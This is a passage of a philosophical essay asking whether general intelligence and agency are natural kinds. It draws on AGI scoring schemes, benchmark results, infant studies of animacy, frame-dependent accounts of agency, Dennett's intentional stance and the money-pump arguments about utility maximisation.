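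The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a harsher comparison, between AGI and phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things released. Chemists gave up phlogiston when oxygen explained burning better. Researchers might likewise give up the idea of general intelligence as a hidden cause if separate abilities explained everything that systems do. The comparison works less well against AGI, because most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, not how it does it. An AI that could do nearly all human cognitive tasks would meet such a definition even if it relied on many unrelated mechanisms.

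### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose that system A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three abilities, while system B scores 65 on all three. With equal weights, A averages 70 and B averages 65, so A seems more intelligent. If the third ability counts double, A averages (90 + 90 + 2 × 30)/4 = 60 and B still averages 65. B ranks higher once the third ability counts for more than about 1.4 times as much as each of the others, and the scores don't determine how much it should count.

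Weights don't always affect the ranking. A system that scored 95, 95 and 70 would beat both A and B under any weighting, because it scores higher on all three abilities. So we can often rank a new model above an old one without choosing weights arbitrarily. Ranking AI models against people is much harder, because their strengths differ.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this using ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed through decades of factor analysis of test scores. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills. In visual processing, for example, perception is worth four points, generating images three, visual reasoning two and scanning a scene one. A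 system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

Psychologists developed this theory before the dispute about AGI, so nobody chose the abilities to suit a particular model. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that choosing the weights and adapting the tests to machines came later.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He thinks general intelligence is a property cluster in Boyd's sense, and that the abilities that hold it together should count for more. He argues that a system that can't store anything new can't build on its experience, while a slow system can still learn over time. He offers an example of unequal weights, based largely on how closely each ability correlates with the general factor in people.

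| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 | Weight in Reynolds's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
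| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Total with equal weights | 27% | 57% | |

These were still the latest scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website in August 2026, although developers had released much stronger models by then.

Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%. They fit poorly with his view that the lack of long-term memory is a fundamental failing, since GPT-5 loses only seven points for it under his weights instead of ten. (He does propose separate tests of whether a system retains what it learns.) The overall score also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 0% because one of its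 scores is zero. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so none of these methods ranks it lower.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also explain that 100% means mastery of every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would presumably score lower, so 100% is a demanding standard rather than the point where general intelligence begins.

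### Fast growth and uneven results

AI's broad abilities have grown quickly since GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Earlier leading models had scored about 1% on it, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

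Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded to the model's release by announcing that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Forrester, a consultancy, had a written definition with four stages and judged that Astra met the first.

This growth has been uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, but none for visual reasoning or for scanning a scene. Astra is much stronger but still has a gap in memory. Forrester points out that when the run ended, Astra lost whatever it had learned while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.

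Neither the growth in scores nor their unevenness shows whether AGI is one thing. An index would rise whether a single capacity were growing or laboratories were improving many separate abilities at once. The general factor in AI benchmarks is ambiguous for much the same reason. GPT-5's low visual scores suggest that vision is partly separate from its other abilities, but a person with poor eyesight would also do badly on visual tests, and we wouldn't say she lacked general intelligence.

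### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers interpret this kind of evidence through beliefs they rarely state. Realists believe intelligence is a single, universal capacity that we can measure in any system. Pluralists believe there are many capacities, each tied to its context, which no universal measure can capture. Many researchers fall in between. For example, someone might believe in one underlying capacity but test each domain separately because no universal test works yet.

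Scaling laws describe the regular improvements that appear when developers make models larger and train them on more data. Realists think these improvements show that models are converging on general intelligence, while pluralists think developers have become good at optimising for the tests they chose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues count as a pluralist, repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. When an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, realists see a leap in reasoning, but pluralists suspect that pass-or-fail scoring has made gradual progress look abrupt.

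According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists and pluralists also expect different dangers. Realists worry most about a superintelligent system that pursues its goals across every domain, and they look for general ways to control such systems. Pluralists pay more attention to harms from particular uses, such as biased software in criminal justice, job losses and misinformation, and they prefer rules for each use.

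These connections between theory and risk seem looser than Oldenburg and colleagues suggest. A pluralist can fear an AI that is superhuman at hacking but poor at interpreting pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI that could attack critical infrastructure and AI that could engineer a pandemic might each arrive before or after AGI, so someone who doubts that AGI is a single threshold still has reason to worry about them.

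Oldenburg and colleagues also identify a problem for pluralism. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature cope with its own environment, then every surviving species is intelligent, including slime moulds, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask how dangerous or efficient a system is compared with others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly avoid this problem because they still compare systems by the range of goals they can achieve and the range of environments they can achieve them in. They can't say exactly how a language model's intelligence compares with a person's, but they can say that the model is far more general than Deep Blue.

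## Is agency in the system or in our description of it?

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence counts any rule for choosing actions as an agent, so even a thermostat gets a score. Most people use the word "agent" more narrowly. Babies seem to distinguish agents from inert objects within their first year, and they expect agents to have something inside them.

### What babies expect inside

In *Young Infants Have Biological Expectations About Animals*, Setoh, Wu and colleagues (2013) showed eight-month-olds unfamiliar objects and then revealed that the objects were hollow. They timed how long the babies looked, because babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them. Some objects moved by themselves, some seemed to respond to people, and some did both. Hughes (2013), in *On Learning Animal-ness*, describes a can that quacked in "conversation" with a researcher. Of these objects,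 only those that did both surprised the babies by being hollow. Fur could take the place of conversation, so a self-moving can covered in beaver fur also surprised them when it turned out to be hollow, but a furry can that had stayed still did not.

Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants’ Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, ran a similar test on 16 ten-month-olds, using one puppet with fur and one with feathers. One puppet moved back and forth by itself, while an actor's hand moved the other in the same way. When the actor showed that both were empty, the babies looked at the self-moving puppet for 34 seconds on average and at the other for 23. The sample is small, but the puppets moved identically, so the difference presumably came from what the babies thought was causing the motion.

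Babies can get the cause of a movement wrong. In a further experiment, one puppet hit the other and set it moving. The babies looked at the two hollow puppets for about the same amount of time, as if both had moved by themselves.

Renée Baillargeon, who led the 2013 study with Setoh, concludes in University of Illinois' *Who's got guts* that babies may have a core understanding of biology. A weaker interpretation is that they expect a self-moving object to have something inside it, but not organs in particular. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021), in *There's something inside*, found support for this in 92 preschoolers, who chose between "X-rays" showing organs, machinery or nothing. Thirty-one children chose the empty X-ray for the puppet that a hand had moved, and 20 chose it for the self-moving one. Children who thought the puppets had insides showed no clear preference, choosing machinery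 74 times and organs 59 times. Younger children are just as unsure about real robots. In *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, three-year-olds attributed mechanical insides to two robots about half the time.

Believing that something is inside, without knowing what, resembles having an essence placeholder. But insides aren't essences, as Gelman and Wellman pointed out. The studies make it plausible that adults, too, are quick to imagine an inner source behind behaviour that looks self-directed, but they didn't test adults or ask anyone about AI. A chatbot converses but has no fur and doesn't move, so by the babies' standards it probably wouldn't need to have insides.

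### Four choices about a thermostat

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer must make choices about how to describe a system before judging whether it is an agent. The paper starts from a standard definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. For each of these four conditions, an observer has to decide what counts as meeting it. The paper calls the four decisions together a reference frame, by analogy with physics, where a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground.

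They use a thermostat as their main example but don't work through it in detail. These are some choices that an observer could make:

| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The system is the sensor, switch and heater, which together can warm a room | The system is the switch alone, which only passes on a signal |
| Source of action | The causal story starts when the switch turns the heater on | The story includes the resident who set the dial, and the thermostat carries out her decision |
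| Goal | "It tries to keep the room at 20°C" is a useful explanation | A goal must be something the system can represent or reconsider |
| Adaptation | Any change of output in response to the temperature counts | Only a change in the rule that links temperature to output counts |

Abel and colleagues support each condition with earlier results. On boundaries, they cite Nan Jiang's work on learning programs that contain a neural network. A programmer can treat the program's random-number generator as part of the agent or as part of its environment, and this choice can change important quantities, including which policy is best. On the source of action, they cite a method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal diagram. Which agents the method finds depends on which variables someone chose to include in the diagram.

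Goals are the hardest condition to pin down. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour by finding a reward that the behaviour would maximise. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. A rock could likewise have the goal of rolling downhill, or of appearing to be a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

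Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that a verdict on agency needs a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they also claim. The zero reward fits everything a system might do, so it predicts nothing, which is a good reason to reject it whatever one's interests are. Changing the boundary may also just change which system is being judged, since a switch and a whole heating system are different things. (Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their case doesn't depend on the boundary alone.) And some systems may count as agents in nearly every reasonable frame. It is hard to think of one that would exclude a crow, although a thermostat is easy to exclude.

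### A test of the system itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of someone's perspective. It could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. That describes a consequence of the view more than it refutes it, but they also propose a test that is supposed to depend only on how a system processes information. It has three classes:

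- **Class I** systems have no memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so anyone who knew the factor could work out the input from the output.
- **Class II** systems can have memory and can transform the input in ways that nobody could reverse, but the rule for doing so, T, stays the same.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule. After each output R, the system updates T by a further rule G, so that the next T is G(T, R).

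According to Kagan and colleagues, only Class III systems can be agents, but not all Class III systems are. The test can therefore rule out agency but can't establish it.

They simulated an example of each class. For Class II they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. For Class III they added a slow mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity and bias in response to its recent activity. When they fed both devices a signal of rising frequency, the test detected a measurable difference between them. The plain memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, while the adaptive one's rose markedly.

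The classification deals less well with thermostats. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers usually use both terms for a device that switches fully on or fully off. By their own definition, such a device shouldn't be in Class I, because you can't work out the exact temperature from knowing that the heating is on. Their simulated thermostat also switches on and off at fixed times regardless of its input, which makes it more like a timer. A simple thermostat still wouldn't count as an agent, since neither class qualifies.

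The more serious problem is that the line between Class II and Class III also seems to depend on how we describe the system. A heater might store a number, multiply the temperature gap by it to decide how hard to run, and increase it whenever the room stays cold. If we count the number as part of the heater's rule, the rule changes and the heater is in Class III. If we count it as part of the heater's memory, the rule is always "multiply by the stored number, then update it", and the heater is in Class II. Kagan and colleagues take the second view of the plain memristor, whose state changes while its equations stay fixed. But the adaptive memristor's equations also stay fixed if we count its sensitivity and bias as part of its state. Abel and colleagues make essentially this point about adaptation.

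The same ambiguity affects a language model after its training ends. The model is a fixed function from text to text, but what a user writes early in a conversation can change how it handles everything that follows.

### Patterns an observer can miss

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers an account in which observers choose how to describe a system, but agency is not arbitrary. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use what we know about how the thing is meant to work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent and ask what it would do if it acted sensibly on its beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess program nearly always take the intentional stance, because assuming that the program wants to win is much easier than tracing its calculations.

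Dennett thinks that treating something as an agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance, is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works doesn't depend on their choice. In 1991 he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody has noticed it. He imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour particle by particle without ever thinking of people as having beliefs, and he thought they would be missing something objective about us.

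This gives a reason to treat the rock differently from the thermostat. If there were a wall across the hill, a goat that wanted to get down would go round it, but the rock would stop against it, so assuming that the rock wants to get down gives the wrong prediction. If someone opens a window in winter, assuming that the thermostat wants to keep the room warm correctly predicts that the heating will run for longer, whether there is a metal strip or a microchip inside. The pattern is real, but assuming a goal adds little, because a short description of the wiring would predict the same thing. Assuming that a chess program wants to win helps far more in predicting its moves.

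On this account agency comes in degrees, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become a formal principle for choosing frames. But the account makes no direct claim about mechanism. Kagan and colleagues would point out that two systems can behave alike and work quite differently inside, so a pattern that held in familiar situations might fail in new ones.

### The ideal agent

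People who treat agency as a natural kind may also assume what a perfect agent would be like. In arguments about AI, the perfect agent is usually a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No human behaves like this. If the maximiser is what an agent really is, then people, animals and today's AI systems are all imperfect agents, and more capable AI should come closer to the ideal. This reasoning relies on teleology, the idea that things tend towards a natural end, which needs an argument to support it.

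The best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. She has a cup of tea and pays a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She is back to her tea but three pennies poorer, and a trader could repeat this until she ran out of money. Agents with consistent preferences can't lose money this way, so competition or their own reflection should push agents towards consistency. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

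One of those conditions is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The tea drinker gets into trouble because her preferences are circular, and her case doesn't show that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options.

A woman might have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make her prefer law. With lives this different, it may well not. Derek Parfit called such goods only roughly comparable. If the higher salary doesn't settle her choice, no single set of numbers can represent her preferences. If both careers were worth 10, the better-paid legal career would be worth more than 10, and she would have to prefer it to writing.

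A trader could try to exploit the gap in a good writer's preferences. She is willing to become a lawyer because she prefers neither career, and then to leave law for a slightly worse writing job because she has no preference between those either. She ends up with a job she likes less than her original one. She can avoid this, without ranking writing against law, if she gives up her current career only for a strictly better one. But she would then also refuse a spell as a lawyer that led to a better writing job, unless she judged the plan as a whole.

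She is still maximising something only in a sense loose enough to include the rock. The money-pump argument doesn't show that agents with gaps in their preferences always lose out, so we can't use it to predict that advanced AI will score every outcome on one scale.

This is a good objection to the ideal but a weaker one to the idea that agency is a kind, because utility maximisation isn't central to agency. None of the four conditions that Abel and colleagues use involves it, and the money pump is an argument about rationality. If a kind is any category that supports good scientific inference, agency probably qualifies about as well as many concepts in biology. Neither agency nor species would meet a stricter standard that required a sharp boundary.

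Selection for goal-directed behaviour could also explain why the features of agency occur together. An animal that can move, sense and handle things does better if it uses those abilities to get food and avoid danger, so evolution favours animals that do. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding success, favours goal-directed behaviour for a similar reason. Neither process has to produce an agent that consistently maximises a utility function. Evolution often produces behaviour that is just good enough, and most animals seem to rely on a loose collection of habits and rules of thumb. A utility function that matched everything an animal did would be extremely complicated, and the animal's preferences would probably still be inconsistent in places.

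Markets push in the same direction, since an AI that could run a company or trade shares by itself would make its owners a lot of money. Developers will try to build one whether or not philosophers think it is a good idea. People in companies also care about their reputations and about other people, but the financial incentive remains. A stronger objection to the market argument is that customers pay for AI that finishes the job, and an AI can do that without having a preference between every pair of possible worlds.

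### Agents that people choose to build

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as a willful being. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he argues that intelligence is a resource for solving problems and need not take the form of an entity. People tend to assume otherwise because learning and acting go together in humans. Yet we call children intelligent for how quickly they learn and adults intelligent for what they can do, and an adult with severe amnesia can be an expert who learns nothing new.

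AI developers usually train a model, test it and then release it, and they can run millions of copies on unrelated tasks. Drexler sees these copies as a pool of resources, not a distinct entity. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. In practice, AI research is a collection of tasks, and AI systems do more and more of them. Self-improvement sounds exotic when it is described as "the AI" improving itself.

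Developers now build and sell AI agents widely, including agents that write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. This seems to count against Drexler's view. He granted in a footnote that powerful agents were possible, but he called their value "surprisingly small" because other arrangements would be just as capable and easier to manage. Marketing isn't proof of agency, and Kagan and colleagues note that the AI industry applies the word inconsistently. But many of these products do pursue a goal through a long series of steps, which is agency in the ordinary sense.

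The success of agents counts against Drexler's estimate of their worth, but not against his claim that intelligence can exist without them. Customers may use agents just because it is convenient to hand over a whole task.

Some features of an agent have to occur together. A system that carries out a long task without supervision has to keep track of its goal, check whether it is making progress and change course when something fails. It doesn't need a goal that outlasts the task, the ability to retrain itself, or a wish to keep running. GPT-6 Astra did well at unfamiliar games without a lasting memory. A developer could add one, and might have good commercial reasons to, but that would be a separate decision, as would giving the system a company's bank details.
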